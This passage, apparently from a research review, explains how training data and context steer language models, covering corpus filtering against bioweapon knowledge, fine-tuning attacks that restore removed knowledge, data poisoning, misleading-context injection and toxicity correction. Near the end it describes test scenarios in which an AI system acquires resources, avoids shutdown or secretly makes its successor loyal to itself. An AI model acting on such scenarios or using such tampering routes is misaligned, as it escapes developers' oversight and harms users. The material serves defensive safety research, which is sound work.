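# Controlling AI model behaviour through curated training data and context inputs

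## How training data and context shape what a model says

A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built around one. What the model writes depends largely on its corpus, the text developers trained it on, and its context, all the text it receives when it answers. Developers choose the corpus. Several parties contribute to the context, including the developer, the user and the deployer, which is the company that builds a product on the model.

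Training data and context consist mostly of ordinary text, which people can select, read and keep on file. This makes them a practical means of controlling a model, and in principle lets outsiders check that control. Checking depends on provenance, the record of where data came from, who may use it and how people have changed it.

### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token that could come next, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

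Suppose the text so far is "The most paracetamol an adult may take in a day is", and only two continuations are in play: "4 g", with a score of 2, and "3 g", with a score of 1. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives 73% and 27%. If someone places a leaflet with a 3 g limit in front of the sentence, the score for "3 g" might rise to 3.5, and its probability to 82%. (The scores are invented for illustration.)

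The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | c, θ) = p(y₁ | c, θ) × p(y₂ | c, y₁, θ) × p(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂, θ) × …

Here c is the context and θ is the model's weights, which number in the billions. Each token depends on everything before it, so an answer that happens to begin with "Yes" will tend to continue as a yes. The formula also gives a way to measure the effect of a piece of context. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the log-probability of a continuation with and without an extra sentence before the question.

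The weights come from training on data D. At each position in the corpus the model assigns a probability to the token that actually came next, and the error is the negative logarithm of that probability: 0.7 if the model gave the right token 50%, 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Training searches for the θ that makes the total error small:

minimise over θ: −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, θ), summed over all tokens xₜ in D

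Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each of which shifts them slightly in the direction that lowers the error on one batch of text. The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has about 379 billion weights, and its first training stage took 450,000 steps of some 34 million tokens each, or 15.1 trillion tokens in all. A drug leaflet of 2,000 tokens would make up about one part in 7.5 billion of that.

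### Changing the weights and changing the context

A change to θ applies in every conversation and every copy of the model until someone trains the model again. It requires a costly training run, and developers cannot easily confine it to one fact because the same weights serve every topic. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on single odd texts and then asked them about other things. After training on a text that linked joy to the colour vermilion, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. This effect was large when the model had given the key word a probability below about one in a thousand before training, and much weaker on unrelated themes such as countries or jobs. The team included the text in 20 to 40 successive batches of only eight samples, far more exposure than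 one document gets in a large corpus, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its usual size.

Text in the context takes effect immediately and requires little effort beyond writing it. It doesn't change θ, so its influence ends when someone removes it. Products with a memory feature can store the text and reinsert it later, in which case the stored copy must be deleted too. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) reports that models overall applied the same information more flexibly when it was in the context than when they had learned it through further training.

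Training affects how much context can change a model's answers. *HealthContradict* (2025) gave medical documents to Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and to Meditron3-8B, a biomedical model made by training Llama further. On questions they had first answered wrongly, Llama kept its wrong answer in 66.5% of cases when given a correct document, and Meditron did so in 38.3%.

### The inputs in order

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. K2-Horizon's corpus consisted of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and about 10 trillion of its tokens were written by models. The K2 team published its pretraining data, but few developers do, so outsiders usually have to rely on summary documents such as datasheets (for datasets) and model cards (for models).

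Midtraining continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text, about 1.9 trillion tokens in K2-Horizon's case. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it still lacks a standard definition, which makes developers' accounts of this stage hard to compare. Even the K2 team released software that can regenerate its midtraining data rather than the data itself.

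Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model family, lists three usual steps. The first is fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) with demonstration data, which are example conversations that show the behaviour to imitate. The second is preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. The third is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes successful ones more likely. The order varies. K2-Horizon's largest model went through reinforcement learning first and demonstrations last, in 13.3 days altogether. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) assesses documentation by whether the developer discloses every stage and explains the objective of each.

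When a model answers, its context begins with the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the developer or deployer, such as "You are a pharmacy assistant. Never recommend a dose above the label." Outsiders usually cannot inspect this prompt, which is why *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) left the content of system prompts out of its survey of providers.

Retrieval fetches documents from a collection or the web and adds them to the context. A retrieved document normally has a title, a date and a publisher, which the product can log or show to the user, so it is easier to keep track of sources here than at any stage of training. The choice of documents is less visible, because a provider can change its retrieval settings without telling anyone. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) also lists tool descriptions, stored memories, the current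 state of the task and the user's request as possible parts of a context.

### An assistant that answers questions about drug doses

A user who took two caplets of Tylenol Extra Strength at 8 a.m. asks a model at noon whether to take two more. The US label allows two caplets (1,000 mg of acetaminophen) every six hours, and at most six caplets (3,000 mg) in 24 hours, so the model should say to wait until 2 p.m. If the user doesn't mention when they took the first dose, the model should ask.

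Models often fail at this. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) put 230 such questions to eight models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra. Each model wrongly approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the rules prohibit. GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg at once, twice a day, because the total stayed within the general ceiling of 4,000 mg, even though each dose exceeded the single-dose limit.

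A developer could edit the corpus by filtering out pages that mention only the general ceiling or by raising the share of product labels. There is some evidence that the make-up of the corpus affects how well models answer drug questions. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) checked 574 drugs and found that Wikipedia and abstracts of medical papers together name 29% of the conditions a drug treats but only 16% of those that rule it out (contraindications). Model accuracy follows the same pattern. On five-option questions, where guessing gives 20%, Qwen2.5 models improved from 31.5% to 49.8% on uses as they grew from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, but stayed between 22% and 27% on contraindications. This is a correlation, since nobody outside the company can count the facts in Qwen's corpus. Missing text also doesn't explain the whole gap, because even where Wikipedia did name the fact, the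 largest model got 84% of uses right but only 40% of contraindications. Adding more label text would probably help but not close the gap.

A small amount of bad text that slips through data curation could undermine it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a test in which Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001% of a training set. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so routine testing would have missed the increase.

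Adding demonstrations is more direct. The developer writes a few thousand conversations in which the assistant checks the time of the last dose, and fine-tunes the model on them. The risk is that the model generalises the lesson too narrowly or too broadly. Lampinen and Chaudhry report that fine-tuning can generalise surprisingly narrowly, so the assistant might check the last dose for Tylenol but not for a cold remedy that also contains acetaminophen. It might also ask about the last dose when the user wants to know how to store the tablets.

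A deployer usually cannot change a model's weights but can retrieve the official medicine leaflet for it. This works if the leaflet contains the answer. When Rayeed and colleagues gave models a passage from the official US label, accuracy on contraindications was 15.8 points higher than with general prose if the label named the condition, and 4.9 points lower if it did not. The choice of passage also matters, since the label's "Contraindications" section named under 3% of the contraindications they checked, while the whole label named 23%. Official leaflets can also disagree. *SAFE* (2025) compares a Portuguese paracetamol leaflet, which gives a maximum of 3 g a day, with one from the Scottish health board NHS Fife, which gives 4 g. An assistant that retrieves the wrong country's leaflet can give a well-sourced answer that contradicts the user's own packet.

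False text in the context can undo these effects, and models differ in which sources they rely on. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, appended one false sentence to medical exam questions. GPT-5.4 then chose the wrong option favoured by the sentence in 21% of cases when the sentence was a made-up clinical claim, and in 49% when it just stated that the option was correct.

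Finally, the deployer can write an instruction. Kousar and colleagues compared a short checklist (strength, earlier doses, elapsed time, 24-hour total and missing information) with a sheet of facts from the labels. The table gives the median change across the eight models, in percentage points.

| Added to the context | Accuracy | Wrongly approved doses | Missing information recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
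| Checklist | −0.2 | −9.2 | +25.0 |
| Drug facts | +3.7 | 0.0 | −13.1 |
| Both | +3.0 | −6.1 | −2.4 |

The checklist made models more cautious, and the facts made them more accurate but more likely to answer when they should have asked. With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini became too cautious. It approved no prohibited doses, but its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9%, slightly below the score for answering yes to every question. A deployer who checked only false approvals would have missed this drop.

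### What different studies can show

The cleanest evidence about training data comes from controlled runs, in which researchers train two models that differ only in their data, so any systematic difference in behaviour comes from the data. Such runs are expensive, so most use small models, and their results can be misleading. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 125 million weights on two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, reversed which version appeared better. With a very low learning rate, their small-model rankings of 23 datasets agreed closely with those from a tuned model of one billion weights, though that is still far smaller than K2-Horizon's largest model, which has 379 billion.

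Fine-tuning experiments start from a model that is already trained, so they can study larger models at lower cost. They can also establish cause, but only for data added late in training and in concentrated form, as in the vermilion case. Tracing studies work backwards from an output or an error to the documents behind it. Without access to the corpus, researchers can only find correlations, such as the one between Wikipedia's coverage and Qwen's accuracy.

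Experiments on context take little compute and can isolate a cause well, because researchers can change one sentence while keeping the model's weights fixed. Their main weakness is a lack of realism. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) varies the memories of an AI agent (a model that acts through tools) inside a purpose-built test system, and acknowledges that its findings may not carry over to commercial products.

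Audits of deployed systems can show how a product behaves but may not show why. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the chat window and through the programming interface that developers use. Accuracy was 3.4 points lower on average in the chat window. The team could not reliably reproduce the gap using publicly circulated system prompts and different settings, and did not attribute it to any one component. Deployed systems can also change over time. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models judge start-up pitches from fictitious founders and repeated the test after a year. One model, still available under the same name, favoured graduates of elite universities about four-fifths as strongly as before. The audit shows that the behaviour changed,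 but the cause could be the weights, the hidden instructions or something else on the provider's side.

Surveys of documentation and legally required disclosures are evidence of what developers have put on record, which may be less than they did. They can also expose gaps that no behavioural test would find. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. Most published detailed safety evaluations, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model offered was the one evaluated.

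## Training experiments that remove material from the corpus

A model that never trains on a piece of information should be unable to reveal it, however cleverly a user asks. Researchers test this idea by training two otherwise identical models, one with the relevant text and one without it. These experiments show that removal works well for specialised facts, such as those in virology papers, and that it withstands later fine-tuning better than safeguards added after training. Removal doesn't stop a model from using the same facts when they appear in its context, and it works less well against bad behaviour such as writing insults.

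### How a web crawl becomes a corpus

Most large corpora begin with a crawl, in which software downloads billions of web pages. Other software then extracts the text and discards menus, adverts and page code. Extraction mistakes are hard to fix later. For instance, if the extractor drops the dosing table from a drug label, the model trains on a label without doses.

Deduplication removes exact and near copies of documents. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer did this to reduce the risk of the model memorising passages.

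A quality classifier scores each document, often by its resemblance to text the developer considers good, and the developer discards documents with low scores. This can unintentionally change what a model knows. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, chose the educational subset of the web dataset FineWeb because models they trained on the default version did poorly on medical tests. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that language models can perform best without data filtering.

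A topic filter removes text on a chosen subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one for "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts related to biological weapons but harmless enough to study openly. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 expert-selected papers to produce a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus. The rest, about 8% of the pretraining documents, could go to a classifier, a small model that scored the text. Looking up words takes very little computation and limited the classifier to a small part of the corpus, so the whole filter added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

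Finally, the developer decides what share of the training text comes from each source. In O'Brien and colleagues' midtraining data, half the tokens came from web pages and 23% from scientific papers. Filtering out hazardous biology also lowers the share of science. In one version, the team therefore replaced deleted midtraining documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

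A developer could publish figures for each of these steps, such as the threshold used and the share of documents removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards often omit the amount of data filtered, which makes it hard to compare developers' results.

### What an imperfect filter misses and wastes

Suppose 0.1% of a 500-billion-token corpus, or 500 million tokens, is unwanted. A filter with 95% recall, meaning that it removes 95% of the unwanted text, would leave 25 million of those tokens in the corpus, as much text as 12,500 drug leaflets of 2,000 tokens each.

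The false-positive rate is the share of harmless text that the filter removes by mistake. At a rate of 5%, the filter discards about 25 billion harmless tokens. Its precision, the share of removed text that was unwanted, is then below 2%, because the corpus contains far more harmless text than unwanted text.

Filtering in two stages can reduce the loss of harmless text. Suppose a blocklist flags 98% of the unwanted text and 8% of the harmless text, and a classifier then removes 97% of the flagged unwanted text but only 10% of the flagged harmless text. Recall is still 95% (0.98 × 0.97), so about 25 million unwanted tokens remain. The harmless loss falls to 4 billion tokens, and the classifier processes only about 40 billion.

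On test documents, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%. Precision was probably lower on the real corpus, because more than a third of the test documents were unwanted, a far higher share than on the web. The blocklist included harmless terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

It is unclear whether filtering too little or filtering too much matters more. A companion post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, concludes that filtering too little is the more common concern, because deleting nearly a tenth of the documents did little harm to the team's models. That may not hold for a subject closer to the unwanted one. Testing this requires new training runs, which, besides their cost, are error-prone and slow to give feedback, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

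### Keeping hazardous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text. They tested hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology relevant to weapons. Many of the questions were guessable (always choosing the longest answer scores 46%), so the team removed 405 that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a completion test, which measures the probability a model assigns to each answer when the options are not listed.

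The table shows accuracy in per cent. Guessing gives 25% on both hazard tests. "Both stages" means the blocklist followed by the classifier. MMLU is a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Hazard, multiple choice | Hazard, completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
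| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist only | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Both stages | Blocklist only | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to about chance on the completion test, but their multiple-choice scores stayed well above chance, perhaps because some questions still allowed informed guesses. General performance barely changed, but the models were already weak, so the experiment cannot rule out losses in more capable models.

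The main reason to filter is resistance to tampering. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, and earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of paper they had removed. The models' hazard scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. For comparison, the team tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of a chosen topic. It failed quickly, even under fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text. The same text had no effect on the filtered models' hazard scores.

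This resistance is limited, because the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information in their context. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to guessing without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. Similarly, filtering a 4 g limit out of the drug-dose assistant's corpus would achieve little if the assistant then retrieved a leaflet that states the limit. Circuit breaking did impair answers based on the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract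 together. Because filtered models can still use information in their context, a provider that keeps its weights private could give only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran a similar experiment with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the margin above the 25% expected from guessing, and that margin fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, prose or code.

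By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' best multiple-choice result was a 50% reduction. The question sets and models differ, so the comparison doesn't show that their filter was better. Also, Anthropic's unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that the experiment could show only a small effect.

Chen and colleagues' more useful finding may be about choosing a filter. They compared classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. A large model given written instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second stage after the small one. The two-stage filter slightly *increased* the trained model's score on weapons questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that their test documents, which a language model had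 written, were too unlike real web pages. A good score on a classifier test is therefore weak evidence that a filter works, and outsiders checking a filter also need results from models trained with and without it.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter must keep or remove a whole document, even when only one paragraph of a long, harmless document is unwanted. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects.

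The researchers labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can describe, such as "references to health and medical information". They then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over the corpus. In one version, loss masking, the model still receives medical tokens as context, but training does not reward it for predicting them. The other version, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives the original token.

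The team trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. For the largest, removing tokens produced a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for removing whole documents. This means that an unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the filtered model's prediction error on medical text. It doesn't mean that the filtered model was 7,000 times worse at answering questions. On two medical exams, however, the filtered models scored close to guessing, and one free-form answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores in other sciences stayed about the same, with a slight loss in biology.

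Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend for virology in models of up to 5 billion weights, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They note that this effect is relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, and that in absolute terms larger filtered models still predict virology text better than smaller ones. The absolute level is the relevant measure for a developer worried about what a model can do.

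The trend may also reverse. Larger models learn more from each example, so Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable one might acquire a dangerous skill from the few samples that a filter misses. Separate research on small numbers of harmful documents gives some support to this concern. Randomly corrupting the labels sharply weakened token filtering, even at low error rates. Lowering the threshold so that the filter removes more text can compensate, but it somewhat weakens everything else the model learns.

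Token filtering also made the knowledge harder to restore. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text to undo token removal as to undo RMU, a leading "unlearning" method that tries to erase knowledge after training. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. That advantage over RMU is much smaller than O'Brien and colleagues' results would suggest, though they studied a different subject, used a larger model and compared filtering with another post-training method.

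Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. The makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Later fine-tuning on those genomes improved some of the abilities that the exclusion was meant to limit. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that, without an unfiltered version of Evo 2, nobody can tell how much the exclusion had reduced those abilities.

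### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering depends on good labels, and it produces a single model that lacks the filtered knowledge, even for users who need it. Developers can instead train on all the data and steer the sensitive knowledge into a part of the model that they can delete.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reserves a small set of weights for the unwanted subject. When a batch of text is labelled as covering that subject, training updates only the reserved weights. When the text is known to be harmless, the software switches those weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

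This method tolerates missed labels because the reserved weights come to specialise in the unwanted subject, and unlabelled text on that subject then mostly changes those weights. The team tested this on a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge and leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. If a document filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens with their full effect.

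Shilov and colleagues then removed biology knowledge from a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, their method left less biology knowledge than either of two filters: a weak one that dropped biology articles, and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method used 5% to 6% more computing power. Restoring the biology knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as with the strict filter, compared with 325 for the weak filter and 50 for RMU. The method is therefore more precise than filtering and tolerates bad labels better, but it resists tampering no better than a strict filter. These findings are all based on prediction error in very small models, and the researchers expect their method, like filtering, to fail when someone supplies the missing knowledge in the context.

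Roland and colleagues extended the approach to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module of extra neurons to each layer for every sensitive subject. When training on virology text, the model can use its general weights, but the text mainly updates the virology module. They trained a model of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions, whereas filtering would require 16 runs. In the five versions they tested, deleting modules removed knowledge nearly as well as filtering, and the removal withstood fine-tuning.

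A simpler method, which trains a filtered model and then adds a small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter) for each subject, did about as well as GRAM in the main tests. GRAM did better when several modules were on together and when half the training data had no labels. In the half-labelled test, GRAM also removed more knowledge than filtering did.

Developers could use such modules to give a vetted laboratory a model with knowledge of virology and give everyone else a model without it. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. The company also acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them. Cybersecurity is a likely example, since finding a flaw in software is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it.

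### When removing bad text backfires

Filtering has a different effect when it targets a behaviour. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. They then tried to make each model less toxic.

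The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100, where lower is better, for responses to prompts from the ToxiGen test. "Steering" means shifting the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text.

| Correction after pretraining | Clean corpus | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the context | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
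| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With each type of correction it was less toxic, though demonstrations made little difference. Strong steering also damaged its general ability to predict text, so the fairest comparison is between the weakly steered 4chan model and the strongly steered clean model. The 4chan model was less toxic and lost less of that ability. Steering worked best when around 10% of the training data was 4chan text and less well above that, but Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own figure by experiment.

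They explain the result through the way models store concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in a space with fewer dimensions than there are concepts, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, scaled to length 1. If E is close to 0, steering can change the concept without affecting others. If it is close to 1, removing toxicity also removes something else. In a toy model, a rare concept became less entangled as the team added more examples of it. After Olmo-1B was trained on 4chan text, simple classifiers could detect toxicity more easily from the model's internal activity. This fits the explanation, but the team did not measure entanglement directly in Olmo-1B.

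These findings can be reconciled with the case for filtering because they concern a different kind of removal. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between removing knowledge and removing propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model that has trained on none of them cannot easily work it out. But a model can produce an insult from ordinary words and attitudes found all over the web, so deleting the worst examples leaves that ability in place and gives the model less material for learning what toxicity is.

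Rathi and Radford's work on refusals supports this distinction. After refusal training, their models with medical tokens removed declined the medical questions they were meant to refuse about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. This is probably because medical terms were unfamiliar to the filtered models and therefore easy to pick out. Toxic text uses familiar words, so a model can't recognise it this way. Even within medicine, the filtered models made only crude distinctions and struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Models trained with document filtering did worse, declining ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

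The distinction remains a hypothesis because no study here compared removing facts with removing bad examples from the same corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar distinction from the wider literature, finding that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

Whether to keep bad examples also depends on who controls the finished model. The benefit Li and colleagues found appears only after correction, and steering is applied while the model runs. A company that serves the model itself can keep steering on, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it off and get the more toxic model.

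Some text contains both knowledge and bad examples. Chen and colleagues propose filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers, along with documents that encourage it to do so. If the distinction between knowledge and bad examples holds, removing the papers should make a model less able to deceive its developers, while removing the encouragement might have little effect or even make later correction harder. Tice and colleagues have directly tested filtering out text about AI.

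## Training experiments that add or rewrite documents

Developers can rewrite unwanted text instead of filtering it out, or add new documents that show the behaviour they want. Another model usually writes this text, since billions of tokens are needed. In small models, both methods improved behaviour more than filtering did. But when OpenAI trained a larger model on stories about well-behaved AI systems, its behaviour changed little except on questions that resembled the stories.

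### Rewriting unsafe web pages

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5 and treated each page according to its score. It rated every page with two classifiers and used the higher rating, which catches more harmful pages but also causes more false alarms.

The model Llama 3.1-8B rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 so that each sentence would be safe to read by itself. The rewritten text exceeded 100 billion tokens and came in 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures. One page, a caption for a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and receives a polite refusal with a reason. The team then turned those dialogues into articles about right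 and wrong, which they call moral education.

They also inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe text, so that the model would learn to associate the marker with harmful material. When the model answers, the marker can then serve as a warning signal. A procedure called SafeBeam keeps several partial answers in play and extends them one token at a time. For each partial answer y it computes

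risk(y) = p(marker | c, y, θ)

where c is the context and θ the model's weights, as before. SafeBeam discards the half of the candidates with the highest risk and continues with the most probable of the rest.

Maini and colleagues tested models with 1.7 billion weights straight after pretraining, after post-training that included refusals, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with.

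| Training | After pretraining | After post-training | After mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 44.1 | 1.6 | 38.8 |
| Rewritten corpus | 28.8 | 0.7 | 23.0 |
| Rewritten corpus, marker and SafeBeam | 11.6 | 0.0 | 8.3 |

All three models looked safe after post-training. Training on harmless mathematics then undid most of the ordinary model's safety gains from post-training, so a developer who tested the models only right after post-training would have missed nearly all the benefit of the rewritten corpus. The marker also had to be present from pretraining. Introducing it only during fine-tuning led to a final attack success rate of about 30%.

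After the mathematics fine-tuning, a model trained only on pages with a score of 0 complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on the ordinary corpus, so filtering alone made the model less safe. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding refusals as well lowered it to 25.1%, and then adding moral education lowered it to 23.0%. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but their chart shows a drop of only 2.1 points for it (their text implies 5.1), compared with 10.2 for rewriting and 8.5 for refusals. The harm from filtering is consistent with the 4chan experiment, in which a model trained on toxic posts was easier to correct. It doesn't contradict filtering's success at limiting virology knowledge, because this test measures willingness to help, not knowledge.

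The timing of the rewritten text matters too. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on 600 billion tokens. Each model saw only safe pages until they added the rewritten pages and refusals, which they did at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. With ordinary text generation, the models were safest straight after pretraining if the new material was added at 20% or 60%, and least safe if it was never added. SafeBeam mostly worked best when the material was included from the start, perhaps because the model then had longer to link the marker to harmful text. A later start also means less rewritten text overall, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate timing. But safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of rewritten text, so quantity alone cannot explain the results.

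Rewriting makes provenance harder to record because each rewritten document has both a source page and a model that altered it. Maini and colleagues published their classifier and rewritten datasets, and they propose that every dataset release include a "Data Safety Report Card". The card shows how the harm scores are distributed and how often harmful phrases occur in each of 14 categories. Outsiders cannot check these figures from the card alone, but they can recount the phrases if they have the dataset.

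### Adding documents about AI systems

The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or attack people. A model that learns to predict this text also learns how characters described as AI tend to behave. If a developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may behave like those characters. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the idea. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text, at a cost of roughly $35,000 per model. In the notation used earlier, they wanted to know how the training data D changes

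p(misaligned action | "You are an AI assistant", scenario, θ)

They call a model's tendency to choose good or bad actions at this stage, before post-training, its alignment prior.

The measurement used 4,174 scenarios written by Claude Opus 4.5, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own. The misaligned action always offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. Claude based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 on a textbook.

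The experiment had four main conditions. The baseline used an ordinary corpus. For the filtered condition, the team removed documents that contained terms such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of pretraining documents, including much neutral writing about AI, and the team repeated other documents to fill the gap. In the other two conditions, the team left the corpus unfiltered and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The documents were research papers, news reports, lectures and science fiction that showed AI systems choosing the misaligned action in one condition and the aligned action in the other. Each of these two conditions had about 2,800 synthetic documents for every article question and none for the textbook questions, which serve as held-out questions.

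The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices and includes versions in which the team added the documents only late in training. The last column covers article questions after post-training, with a system prompt describing the model as "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

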